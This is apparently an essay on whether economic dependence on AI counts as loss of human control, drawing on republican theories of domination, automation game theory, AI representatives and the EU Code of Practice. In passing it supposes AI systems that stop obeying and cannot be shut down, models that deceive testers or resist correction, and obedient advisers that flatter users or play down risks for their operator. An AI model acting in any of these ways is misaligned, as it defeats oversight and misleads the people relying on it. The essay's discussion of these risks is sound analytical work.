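1. To interfere with a choice is to remove one of the options, attach a penalty to it, deceive the person about it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things.
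2. Anyone who can interfere at will in another person's choices dominates her, even if he never does it.
3. A dominated person is unfree, because she acts as she wishes only with someone else's permission.
4. A provider who can stop someone's only income at will can attach a penalty to almost anything she does.
5. Someone who lives on such an income is therefore unfree, however generous the provider is.

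Pettit describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude, but not freedom in the republican sense, because he could have decided otherwise.

Pettit thinks this kind of power is a serious wrong only when it threatens a person's basic liberties, such as managing her own affairs, speaking, associating with others and moving house. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Protection against such power need not be absolute, because the prospect of public disgrace may be enough to restrain a powerful person. A person can also be dominated without knowing it. If a resident of the example country discovers that for ten years a minister could have stopped her payment on a whim, she learns that she was less free than she thought.

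Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, or ranking beneath another person. Pettit illustrates the difference with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's account, Torvald's goodwill could solve Nora's problem, whereas Pettit thinks she needs a change in the law. Similarly, a modest, well-meaning minister would remove Kolodny's complaint but not Pettit's. However, the owners of the AI firms may have far more influence over public life than other residents do, even if no owner can do anything to any particular resident. That inequality can make people inferior in Kolodny's sense without anyone dominating them, so his account covers a complaint that Pettit's leaves out.

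### Workers had masters too

Automation did not create this kind of dependence. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares American employers to communist dictatorships because employers govern their workers without answering to them. *Talking About Private Government*, a review of economists' replies to the book, summarises her argument that workers have practically no say over their conditions, that employers scrutinise and punish what workers do in their own time, and that only a small minority can realistically leave.

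If Anderson is right, a wage did not make most people independent, so they did not lose independence merely by losing their jobs. A warehouse worker who now lives on the public payment no longer has a supervisor who can fire her for a remark on social media. Whether she is freer depends on who can stop the payment and on what grounds.

Pettit made a republican case for a basic income in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007). A worker who can live without her wage doesn't have to put up with a bullying employer. Jubb examines such arguments in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* (2008). He thinks people are free from domination in markets if they can leave the labour market or have effective market power, but denies that a basic income alone would be enough to protect them.

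The example country shows one reason for caution. A basic income protects a worker from her employer because she can quit and live on it, but it doesn't make her independent of the state that pays it.

### Power that its subjects control

The fourth step of the republican argument applies only to a provider who can stop the income *at will*. For Pettit, power does not dominate people who control it. *Digital Domination* (2025) says that republican freedom requires both more and less than freedom from interference. A slave is still unfree when a kind master leaves him alone, but a tax that citizens control does not dominate them even though it takes their money.

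The public payment can therefore pass the republican test. If the residents share equally in effective control of parliament, as Pettit's conditions for popular control require, parliament's power to cut the payment does not make it their master. A resident who opposed a cut could then reasonably regard it as bad luck.

Pettit treats public support as a remedy for domination. He mentions people whose hard-earned skills became redundant because of a new technology. Welfare laws give them the means to use their basic liberties and prevent others from exploiting their poverty to impose contracts that would leave them at someone's mercy.

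This greatly limits what the republican argument can prove. Living on the payment subjects residents to domination only if they don't control the government that pays it, so we can't infer from their dependence that they have lost that control. Dependence might cause popular control to fail, but the idea of domination gives no grounds for thinking so. If popular control has already failed, the argument explains why a generous payment would not make up for the loss.

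Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the republican solution contradicts itself. To be free from domination by the government, the people must be powerful enough to resist it, but with that much power they could also dominate any individual. In the example country, the voters who protect a resident from parliament might also use their power against her.

Pettit replies that the people can be powerful without being able to do whatever they like. He distinguishes a local council, which can make a new plan for any situation, from a team of lifeguards with ready plans for a few emergencies. Citizens are like the lifeguards because they have procedures for replacing a government or challenging it in court, but none for choosing an individual and ruining her. Similarly, drivers cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives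 them no way to attack cyclists together.

The reply works for a single critic whose payment the law protects. It is less reassuring for an unpopular minority, since a majority can elect a party that has promised to cut that minority's payments. Elections alone would therefore not make the payment safe for everyone. Pettit relies here on other protections, including general laws that treat like cases alike and judges who don't answer to the government.

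### Three versions of the payment

Suppose first that a conscientious minister decides who gets the payment and has never refused anyone. Residents still have good reason to be polite to him, and a journalist has good reason to leave his expenses alone. Pettit calls the minister's power discriminatory because he can treat one person differently from another in the same position. The arrangement fails the eyeball test even if he approves every application.

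In the original example, an ordinary law gives everyone the payment. If courts enforce the law, the journalist can investigate the minister without losing her income. Parliament can still reduce everybody's payment, so she now depends on how well citizens control parliament. If a few owners effectively choose its members, her income depends on those owners instead of the minister.

A constitution could protect the payment from parliament as well, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority to reduce it. If the constitution guarantees a fixed sum and prices rise by 3% a year, the payment loses half its value in about 23 years without anybody voting for a cut. If it guarantees half of national income instead, the payment keeps up, but later voters can't move any of that money to flood defences without a two-thirds majority. Residents become more secure individually but lose some of their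 collective power to change policy.

A legal guarantee also depends on someone carrying it out. A minister who ran the payment system alone could ignore a court order to restore the journalist's income, so that system needs divided control as much as the police systems do.

Her freedom to leave matters too. Pettit says that a state has corralling power over its citizens if it can stop them from leaving. The example country doesn't stop anyone, but if it stops paying people who emigrate, hardly anyone can afford to go. Continuing to pay emigrants for a few years would make leaving a real option, provided another country would admit them.

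### How likely is interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two liberal critics of Pettit, deny that a kind master's power is itself a loss of freedom. According to Shnayderman's *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, the dispute is about what freedom from other people consists of. Carter and Kramer think it is simply the absence of interference, while Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner think it is above all the absence of arbitrary power to interfere.

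Carter and Kramer can still explain why slaves are unfree, since most masters are likely to interfere a great deal. According to Goldwater, they concede that this makes a slave's unfreedom contingent and a matter of probability, which Pettit considers inadequate. Carter's *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) suggests that the two sides may often reach the same verdict anyway. One reason might be that power and interference, though different, usually occur together. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* starts from the common intuition that some kinds of power reduce a person's freedom a lot, others less, and others perhaps not at all.

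The disagreement shows up when a provider really is kind. Imagine two countries in which a critic of the government may lose her payment:

| | Who could stop her payment | Chance each year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | A kind minister, whenever he likes | 0.1% | 5% |
| Country B | Nobody now, but a hostile party might win power, change the law and use it against critics | 0.5% | 22% |

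By Carter and Kramer's standard, the critic is freer in country A because she is less likely to suffer for what she says. Pettit agrees that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely. But he distinguishes the possibility that someone with power over you will use it from the possibility that someone will gain such power. The critic has reason to worry in both countries, but only in country A does she already have a master.

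Republicans also point out that a dependent person can make interference less likely by flattering her provider. If freedom depended only on the probability of interference, flattery could make her free, which sounds wrong. Liberals can reply by counting combinations of actions. The flatterer can keep her payment or criticise the minister, but not both, so she is less free than someone who can do both. This is a good reply only if the provider would punish her. If the provider would never punish anyone, liberals accept that she is free.

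Pettit's position also has a weakness, because he doesn't say how much extra risk is worth accepting to be rid of a master. A critic with young children might sensibly prefer country A for its safety, but that choice wouldn't give her or her fellow citizens any more control over the minister. Even if the liberal reply succeeds, it shows only that well-treated people can be free, not that they govern. Control is an ability, and people don't gain it just because someone else is unlikely to act against them.

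### When nobody is the master

Competition can harm residents even when no owner or minister intends it. Suppose every food firm in the example country stops delivering to remote villages because the routes lose money. No firm has threatened the villagers or wants anything from them, and any firm that kept delivering would lose business to its rivals.

Anderson's comparison with dictatorship fits such cases poorly because nobody gives orders. An essay on an LSE blog makes this point about Uber. When taxi drivers stopped serving airports to protest Donald Trump's travel ban, Uber turned off surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. Critics said the lower fares encouraged passengers to break the strike. The lower fares also gave Uber's own drivers less reason to work, though Uber gave them no order.

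Uber can still dominate its drivers because it chooses the price, whereas nobody chooses the result in the food market. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, meaning something that pursues a goal, guided by its view of the circumstances. The market as a whole has no goal, even though the firms in it do. The firms might secretly agree to starve the villages, but until they do, the villagers face only the possibility that a dominating group will form.

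Some writers would stretch the word "domination" and say that the market itself dominates people. This captures how powerless the villagers are, but it leaves out the objection to the kind master, which was that people needed his permission. A market can't grant or withdraw permission, and nobody can get better treatment from it through flattery.

The villagers have a complaint even if they have no master. Pettit argues that an injustice need not have an offender. The complaint may be against a bystander who could put things right, usually the state. Parliament could pay for the deliveries or require every firm to share the cost, and it would be at fault if it did neither. The villagers may also come to have a master if one company offers to feed them in return for their land.

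The idea of domination therefore poorly describes the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which an economy drifts away from what people want without anyone deciding that it should. People keep control as long as parliament can still correct the drift. If no one can correct it, they have lost control without gaining a master, so republican theory is not the best way to describe what happened.

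### People who already live without working

Several groups already live on income that doesn't come from current work. Their rights differ, so comparing them makes it easier to see how much paid work contributes to independence.

| Group | Income | Legal rights | Exit | Political voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pensioners in a democracy | A payment under ordinary law | Full | They can move, but can't choose another payer | A vote |
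| Heirs who never work | Their own property | Full | Easy | A vote, and often influence through money |
| Children | Their parents' support | Limited, with protection from abuse | Almost none | None |
| Citizens of oil monarchies | Often public jobs, subsidies and services paid for by oil | Usually weak against the ruler | Often possible, but at the cost of their benefits | Little or none |
| Residents of the example country | A payment under ordinary law | Full | Possible only if another country admits them | A vote |

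Heirs are the clearest evidence that a person can be independent without working. A woman who inherits a large, varied portfolio doesn't have to please an employer or a government minister, and if one company mistreats her she can sell its shares. Her property secures her independence better than a wage would. She depends on courts and police to protect that property, as every property owner does.

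State pensioners own much less and can't switch to another government. They are safer than people who depend on a kind relative because the law sets what they will receive, officials can't easily single them out, and they can vote against a party that threatens their pensions. Their position is most like that of the residents of the example country.

People can be well cared for without having control over their lives. A child with loving parents may have everything she needs and no say in where she lives. Few people object, because her parents' power is supposed to serve her interests and end when she grows up. Adults in the example country would be in a similar position if benevolent owners made every important decision, except that they would never reach an age at which the owners' power ended.

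Many citizens of oil monarchies have jobs, so the absence of paid work can't explain their lack of political power. They may live comfortably and still have no lawful way to replace the ruler, as in Oman, and a larger allowance would not give them one.

A person can therefore be independent without paid work, as heirs are, or have a job without much independence, like the workers Anderson describes. These cases show that legal rights, property and a vote that officials respect can each protect people in ways that a job may not. They can't show that an entire population would keep political control after it stopped working, since heirs and pensioners live in countries where most adults still work.

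### Is disempowerment bad in itself?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three ways AI could disempower people: "domination", which is illegitimate power over them; "incapacitation", the loss of their capacity to build a good life; and "disenfranchisement", humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Power over someone does not always disempower her. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it.

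The residents of the example country are not incapacitated, because they can afford good homes and have plenty of time for friends and projects. Humanity also keeps its influence there if owners still make real choices, since Bales counts even one human dictator's whims as human influence. The country would therefore not be disenfranchised in his sense even if most residents had no influence at all. His category fits the fear of machines taking over, but it doesn't capture the concentration of power among people.

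Bales mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad, and suggests that some cases might be desirable. He observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from a loss of democratic control. Anyone who thinks disempowerment is bad in itself therefore has to say who is losing power and how they were using it.

Others argue that losing control need not be bad. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* distinguishes a future in which people receive less than 1% of world income but live well, which the commenter finds acceptable, from one in which they are poor and oppressed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

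People may well govern themselves badly, and a low share of income is not a misfortune if they have all they need. But the comment's phrase "generally treated well" leaves out who decides how people are treated and whether they could change it. A resident who controls her government and one who lives under a kind autocrat may have the same income and both be content.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people could become "happy slaves", content to let an AI system choose their dinner, partner, job and vote. The comparison to slavery is misleading if people can ignore the advice whenever they like, but more accurate if they can no longer form their own aims. They would then have nothing to pursue through their choices, even with a secure income and honest elections.

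Suppose two countries have identical laws and living standards for 50 years. In the first, voters could have changed the laws at any time but never wanted to. In the second, voters could not have changed anything, but the owners happened to want the same laws as the voters. If control is valuable only for its results, nothing went wrong in the second country. But its people were lucky, and could not have known at the start that they would be. They had as much reason as anyone to want a way to correct the owners, even though they never needed one.

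## Whether a loss that people chose is still a loss

A passenger who hires a pilot still controls her journey. She can't fly the plane, but she chose the destination and is more likely to reach it than if she took the controls herself. The people of the example country could say the same about their economy. They wanted food, medicine and free time, and they let machines provide them. If handing over a task is a way to exercise control, they may not have lost any.

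Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, applies this idea to whole societies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation", and he compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. The comparison explains why people might want to delegate, but it doesn't show that they would stay in charge afterwards, because a ten-year-old doesn't choose her parents and can't dismiss them.

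### What makes delegation genuine

The passenger keeps control because she made an informed choice, can end the arrangement and has a real alternative.

An airline passenger can make an informed choice to fly without understanding the engines, but she needs to know where the plane is going, roughly what could go wrong, and how she would notice. If a health ministry hands its budget to an AI system to save staff costs, and nobody asks how the system ranks patients, the ministry has chosen the savings without making an informed choice about the ranking.

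People may have to wait before they can end an arrangement. Nobody can dismiss a pilot at 10,000 metres, but the flight lands in a few hours and the passenger need never fly with him again. Similarly, in Pettit's example, a friend holds someone's passport and returns it only at a week's notice. Such a delay is compatible with control if the person who must wait accepted it in advance and the other person can't extend it. An AI system that people depend on too heavily to switch off or redirect fails this condition, whatever the terms of the contract.

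A real alternative is one a person could live with. If an island's last ferry service closes, the islanders still buy plane tickets willingly, but the airline can treat them much as it likes because they have no other way to travel. Residents of the example country who dislike the bread at one AI-run bakery can easily switch to another, but switching doesn't help those who object to AI-run production itself.

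When these conditions fail, consent does not put people back in control. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that normally justifies letting people make their own contracts. The seller's consent affects whether he can complain about the buyer, but even if he signed gladly, he must now obey the buyer's orders.

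### Two firms that choose freely

People can also each choose freely and together produce an outcome that none of them chose. In a simple example, two firms each pay their workers $4 million a year. The workers spend all of it on the two firms' products, and other customers spend another $6 million. The firms split these sales equally, so each takes in $7 million and makes a $3 million profit. An AI system could do all the work at either firm for $1 million a year.

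If one firm automates alone, its workers lose their wages and total sales fall to $10 million. Each firm takes in $5 million, but the automated firm makes a profit of $4 million and its rival makes $1 million. If both automate, total sales fall to $6 million and each firm's profit is $2 million.

| Profits in $ million | Firm B keeps people | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps people | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
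| Firm A automates | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Each firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate, without being forced or deceived, and make $2 million, although they could have made $3 million if both had kept their workers.

The example is a small case of the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). In the model, a firm that automates keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only part of the resulting fall in sales. With two firms it bears half, and with ten firms a tenth, so more competition makes the problem worse. Firms automate even when they foresee the result, because even if they all agree that restraint would be better, each still gains by breaking the agreement.

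Now suppose that each firm would make $5 million if both automated. Automating is still the best choice for each, but it also gives both their best result, so the dilemma disappears. Any figure above $3 million has this effect. In the model, the dismissed workers would only need to recover more than a quarter of their lost wages, through new jobs or compensation for losing their old ones, for both firms to earn more after automating than before.

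A basic income works differently, because people with jobs receive it too. If it added $4 million to spending in every case, each profit in the table would rise by $2 million. The firms would still automate, and each would make $4 million when it could have made $5 million. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive. In the example, a tax of just over $1 million on each firm that automates would lead both to keep their workers.

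Real firms automate by degrees, which makes the dilemma harder to dismiss. When each further task is more difficult to automate than the last, firms in the model can automate too much even if some automation benefits them all. With one set of illustrative values, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

The model is theoretical, and its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on these products. It also concerns lost income rather than lost control. In the example country, the public payment and the owners' spending may keep sales high, so the version where everybody makes $5 million could well apply to the firms there.

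But the table leaves out the residents' interest in control. If both firms make $5 million, together they make $4 million more than if they had kept their workers. If the residents lose influence that is worth more than that to them, automation leaves the country worse off overall, even though neither firm regrets it. If the residents lose no income and don't value control for its own sake, there may be nothing to regret. Nobody knows how to put a dollar value on such influence, and gains to owners don't necessarily make up for losses to everyone else. Two people could agree about everything the firms will do and disagree only about whether the gains make up for the lost influence.

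### Can the competitors stop?

Firms and governments usually deal with each other more than once, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two firms choose again every year, and each keeps its workers until the other automates. A firm that automates first gains $1 million that year and loses $1 million every year afterwards. It does better by not automating first if it values each year's profits at least half as much as the previous year's.

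Davidson expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to coordinate to keep their power. He thinks they could do so fairly easily if truthful AI warned them that competition was about to take it away. He guesses that the loss of control by all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

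The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he imagines a world in which everyone has a highly capable AI system that obeys them. Each person, company and government has to let its system act without waiting for human approval, or lose to others that do. People thus give up power voluntarily, without any system disobeying. He doubts that people who had failed to agree to pause building such systems could agree to stop using them.

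Davidson's argument is much stronger for a small group whose members can watch one another than for thousands of bakeries, which could hide how much they had automated, might go bankrupt before the second year, and could break competition law by agreeing to hold back. Most people also have little reason to be reassured by it, because if a few dozen leaders coordinate to protect their own power, the residents of the example country may have lost control even though humanity as a whole hasn't.

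### Choosing for people not yet born

Suppose the residents did choose their economy in a referendum. If people vote from the age of 18 to about 80 and all age groups are the same size, then after 31 years half the electorate will have had no say in that choice. After 62 years nobody who voted in the referendum will be left. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in a letter to James Madison in 1789, when people died younger, and concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years.

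Taken literally, the principle that one generation can't bind the next without its consent would make government almost impossible. Nobody agrees in advance to the language, roads or debts of the country they are born into, and most people don't think this deprives them of control. A later generation can also repeal an old law it dislikes.

Economic leverage is harder for a later generation to recover than a legal right. Children can restore a right to strike that their parents gave up, but they can't use it if their parents let machines take over all the work, because they would have no jobs to walk out of. They could vote for a law that requires firms to employ people, but that law would depend on the votes that their leverage was supposed to protect.

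On the other hand, parents who refuse to automate also decide something for their children. A woman who spends 40 years working in a warehouse might wish her grandparents had automated the job, even if that had weakened her bargaining position. Each generation can reasonably give up work it doesn't want, but it can consent only for itself. It therefore owes the next one a way to change course that doesn't depend on jobs, such as votes attached to shares in the firms or shared control of the police systems.

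The first generation is also best able to secure these protections. At the US labour share of late 2026, a general strike in the earlier model would cut output by 78%, compared with about 6% in the example country. Workers could demand a great deal in return for accepting automation while the labour share was still high, but their grandchildren would have far less to bargain with.

### AI advisers and representatives

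Obedient AI might also help people keep control. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that most of these worries would go away if every person had a loyal AI representative that could compete with everybody else's. People would need these representatives before they lost power. A representative could invest a poor person's savings as skilfully as a rich person's, and warn people when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters of a government. Greenblatt presents the idea as a quick guess, written in about an hour and a half.

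Following public affairs takes more time than one vote seems to justify, which weakens popular control. Advisers of this kind would deal with that problem. If all citizens owned the AI firms equally, an adviser could read the accounts overnight, explain to a citizen what the chairman had left out, and cast her vote as she wanted. If parliament passed a 900-page budget, the adviser could tell her that one clause let a minister suspend individual payments.

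AI advisers could also make agreements easier to reach. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, applies this idea to AI agents in the hopeful essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. For example, 3,000 people who live near a planned data centre could never negotiate with its owner one by one, but their agents might work out in an afternoon what each would accept. Forethought, a research organisation, also thinks near-term AI could help groups coordinate and hold one another to account. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents help people at a gathering negotiate community decisions. But reaching agreements in a small community is very different from controlling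 a national economy, where the other side may not want to negotiate.

Some people would have better advisers than others. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a small test at its San Francisco office, *Project Deal*, to see whether stronger models would get better deals when AI agents negotiated for both sides. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees, who had $100 each. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. The sums were small and the participants worked for an AI company. But a voter with a poor adviser would find her disadvantage even harder to notice, because political advice has no price to compare.

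Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the gap between individuals and institutions to matter most. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but she has some chance of outwitting them because they are human. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) points out that a company could buy far more computing power for its AI representative than she could for hers. The company's systems could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal advisers would work for people who want different things. Kulveit thinks representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state whose purpose was to empower its citizens.

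A commenter on Kulveit's post suggests that the government could assign every citizen an equally powerful representative, and that these could debate under fixed rules in an enormous parliament. This would solve unequal access, at least inside that parliament. But a commenter on Greenblatt's post warns that a government in charge of such a system could require the representatives to be loyal to its laws first, and then rewrite the laws. Another replies that the powerful include rivals who would have reasons to defend the system as well as to corrupt it. An opposition party, for instance, would gain from advisers that told voters the truth about the government.

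Commercial advisers have a different problem. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of markets with AI agents, predicts that firms will design the agents and make money from them. In the example country, an adviser would probably come from one of the firms that parliament taxes. If that firm is the operator, it could tell the adviser to play down the case for a higher tax, and a perfectly obedient adviser would do so. Greenblatt proposes requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that a union or charity could offer its own advisers. That would give people a choice, though they might not choose the most truthful adviser. Davidson, trying to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, imagines customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks.

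Even an excellent adviser can't give people leverage they no longer have. The commenter who worried about government control also asks what a representative could do for a menial worker whom robots have completely outclassed, since he has nothing to bargain with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a related result about workers whose AI agents negotiate compensation for lost jobs. In the two-firm example, if each firm had to pay its dismissed workers $1 million, each would still do better by automating, and both would still end up with $2 million. A bargain between a firm and its workers doesn't account for the losses that fall on the other firm.

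Advice helps most where people still have a power but use it badly. Honest advisers could make the residents much better voters, which would increase popular control if officials obeyed election results. If the interior minister refused to leave office, the advisers could explain which laws he was breaking, but they couldn't make the police systems stop obeying him.

AI advice also has to come early enough to act on. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, but worries that people will take irreversible steps before they ask. A resident who gets her AI adviser while she still has a job can join a strike for better protections. If she gets it ten years later, she may learn what she should have done but no longer be able to do it.

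### A referendum, a race and a drift

The example country could have reached its present state in three ways. In the first, the government holds a referendum while most people still have jobs. After a year of debate, 62% vote to automate, under a law that requires trained crews, food reserves and a fresh vote every 15 years. This is delegation, and the residents stay in control as long as the crews can do their work and officials would obey a vote to turn back. In the second, the law provides no way back, so the voters use their control to give it up, like the person in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery. In the third, the government holds the vote only after the firms have dismissed nearly everyone and nobody else can run the farms. Residents could still vote against automation, but doing so would cause a famine.

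In the second case, the country's neighbours automate first and its firms start losing customers abroad. Parliament would prefer to go slowly but votes to catch up. As with the two firms, each country's parliament has made a decision, but none has chosen the overall result. If automation everywhere leaves people better off than restraint everywhere would have, even counting the influence they lose, they have little to regret. If it leaves them worse off, their consent means little, because the only acceptable alternative was a joint agreement that no parliament could make alone. They never controlled their neighbours, so the control they lost was the ability to keep a slower economy without intolerable hardship. They may still be able to decide how they are treated in the new economy.

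In the third case, the original one, firms automated one at a time and nobody voted on it. Customers agreed to buy cheaper bread, not to have an economy without workers. But this gradual change doesn't prove that people lost control. If voters understood what was happening and parliament could have stopped it at any time, they kept control and allowed it. If parliament could have stopped it at first but can't correct it now, they lost control without ever deciding to.

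Suppose two countries that depend on AI now have the same laws, owners and emergency crews, but one chose this dependence in a referendum and the other drifted into it. Their people have the same control today if they have the same ability to change course, although those who drifted have more reason to complain about how they got there. The referendum is still useful evidence, because it shows that voters were once able to decide collectively about automation and have officials carry out the decision. Nobody will know whether voters in the other country can do the same until they try.

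## What would change if economic dependence were classed as loss of control

Classing economic dependence as loss of control would not change how much power the residents of the example country have over it, but it could affect what other people do about their situation. For example, a law on loss of control requires certain companies to run certain tests, and a government that has promised to prevent loss of control must decide when it has succeeded.

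### Reasons to use the term widely

Economic dependence may last as long as a loss of control over the AI systems themselves. Suppose that in one country the AI systems that run the economy stop obeying anyone, and nobody can shut them down. In another, the systems obey a few owners who ignore elections, and shutting them down would cause a famine. Most people in either country can't change its course, and their grandchildren may not be able to either. If the two outcomes are about equally likely, a government has as much reason to prepare for the second as for the first.

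The narrow meaning may also affect what researchers study. Stix et al. and Uuk et al., for example, both set economic dependence aside. If ministries fund research on loss of control using the same narrow meaning, they will pay mainly for tests of whether models deceive people or resist correction. This argument is plausible but hard to check, because ministries might neglect dependence whatever it was called, since it is harder to study.

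The best argument for a wide term is that a narrow one could make the problem look solved when it isn't. Suppose every model in the example country passes its safety tests, and the government announces that it has solved the problem of control. Voters might reasonably take this to mean that they are still in charge, even if nothing they vote for happens any more. Kulveit and colleagues think that keeping a society of obedient AI systems in line with what people want may be harder than preventing AI systems from pursuing openly harmful goals.

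### Reasons to keep it narrow

The two problems have different causes, and different people can fix them. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that has learned to deceive its testers, but retraining can't undo a country's dependence on obedient models, which thousands of firms created by automating. The effect of that dependence on residents depends on who owns those firms and who can cut the public payment.

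A developer can't test a model for economic dependence. The same model might run hospitals in a country with trained emergency crews and in a country without any. It would behave identically in a laboratory, but only the second country would be in serious trouble if it had to switch the model off.

A term can also become less useful as people apply it to more things. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam found that psychology's concepts of harm had widened to cover new kinds of harm, which he calls horizontal creep, and milder cases, which he calls vertical creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), a later review, gives bullying as an example. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It later came to include adults' behaviour at work (horizontal creep) and acts that were unintentional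 or happened only once (vertical creep).

Classing economic dependence as loss of control would be horizontal creep, because it would extend the term to a new kind of case, in which AI systems still follow instructions. Vertical creep might follow, extending the term to milder cases, such as a bakery that can't take orders when its software fails.

Concept creep can do good. The 2021 review points out that when people began to call negligent parenting a form of abuse, they recognised it as a problem that needed a remedy. It also reports that people with broader concepts of mental illness view seeking help more favourably. Similarly, residents who thought they were losing control might demand protection while they still had jobs and could strike.

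The review also describes drawbacks of broad concepts, which may trivialise severe harms and encourage people to divide the world into victims and villains. In one line of research, people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that the men responsible had acted deliberately. It would often be a mistake to see economic dependence as deliberate too. If firms automated one at a time to stay in business, residents could spend years looking for someone to blame instead of seeking the change in the law that they needed.

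Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, tested whether broadening a concept of harm makes the harm seem less serious. In five studies, 1,819 Americans read marginal examples, severe examples or a mixture of both, concerning workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. The broader concepts appeared less serious. But the studies broadened the concepts by adding milder cases, and supporters of a wide term say that permanent disempowerment is as bad as a technical failure. The result therefore applies better to the bakery than to a country whose people have lost all influence.

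Stix and colleagues worry that raising the alarm about events that fall short of loss of control would be "crying wolf", and could make the public dismiss the whole danger as speculative. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to investigate 50 reports a year, and receives ten about models that resist instructions. If firms also had to report every AI system they couldn't replace, it might receive 1,000 more. If the staff then chose reports at random, they would investigate one of the original ten about every two years.

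The regulator could avoid this by using two separate forms, but then it would be treating them as two different problems. However, Stix and colleagues blame false alarms on the lack of a usable definition, which they say could also cause people to miss early warnings. A wide definition would therefore be less risky if it were precise.

### Applying the EU's duty to the example country

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a test case for counting economic dependence as loss of control. A company that signs the Code must assess certain risks of its model, including loss of control, before putting it on the market, and may go ahead only if it finds those risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary and gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act.

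Suppose the example country belongs to the EU, the Code counts economic dependence as loss of control, and three companies supply the models that all the AI-run firms use.

Only the three companies would have to assess the risk, even though the decisions of the bakeries, the power company and the health ministry made the country dependent. This part of the Code covers only providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

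Each company would then need a way to measure dependence. The Code regards 20 working days as long enough for most evaluations, and a company could test in that time whether its model stops when ordered to. To assess dependence, though, it would have to find out how long hospitals could manage without AI and whether officials would obey an election result. The Code allows market analyses and interviews, so the company could ask, but hospitals might not know the answer, and officials who planned to ignore an election result would be unlikely to admit it.

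The company must also set measurable levels of risk, defined by what the model can do. It might propose that the risk becomes unacceptable when firms that use its model produce half the country's food. That threshold isn't enough by itself, because it describes the model's customers rather than its capabilities. The company could add a capability, such as the ability to run a food supply chain without staff. But a model with that ability would be harmless while ten firms used it and dangerous once every firm did, even if the model hadn't changed.

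If the company found the risk unacceptable, the Code would require it to take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If the other two companies could take over its customers, the country would be as dependent on AI as before. If they couldn't, the recall would interrupt about a third of production and cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Assessing the model earlier wouldn't solve this problem, because hardly anyone depends on a model before it goes on sale.

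The Code's examples of safety measures are also poorly suited to dependence. A company can filter its training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, but neither measure would teach people to run a farm without AI. A more promising example is offering tools that others can use to reduce the risk. The company could give health officials software that shows which hospitals would lose money under a new instruction to the budget system. This would help officials redirect the system, but they would still depend on it.

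The Code already has a better place for economic dependence. It names four risks, including loss of control. When companies look for other risks, they must consider examples that include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. If capability levels are unsuitable for a risk they identify this way, they may use a standard that isn't based on the model's capabilities. They don't have this option for the four named risks, so reclassifying dependence as loss of control would make it harder to assess under the present rules.

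Even the better category would leave out dependence on older models, because a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The bakeries in the example country, for example, may run well on cheap, old ones.

A legislature could class economic dependence as loss of control and write new duties for it. But it would have to give those duties to different people and base them on different measurements than it would for other kinds of loss of control, and it could do that just as well under another name.

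### Laws that fit dependence better

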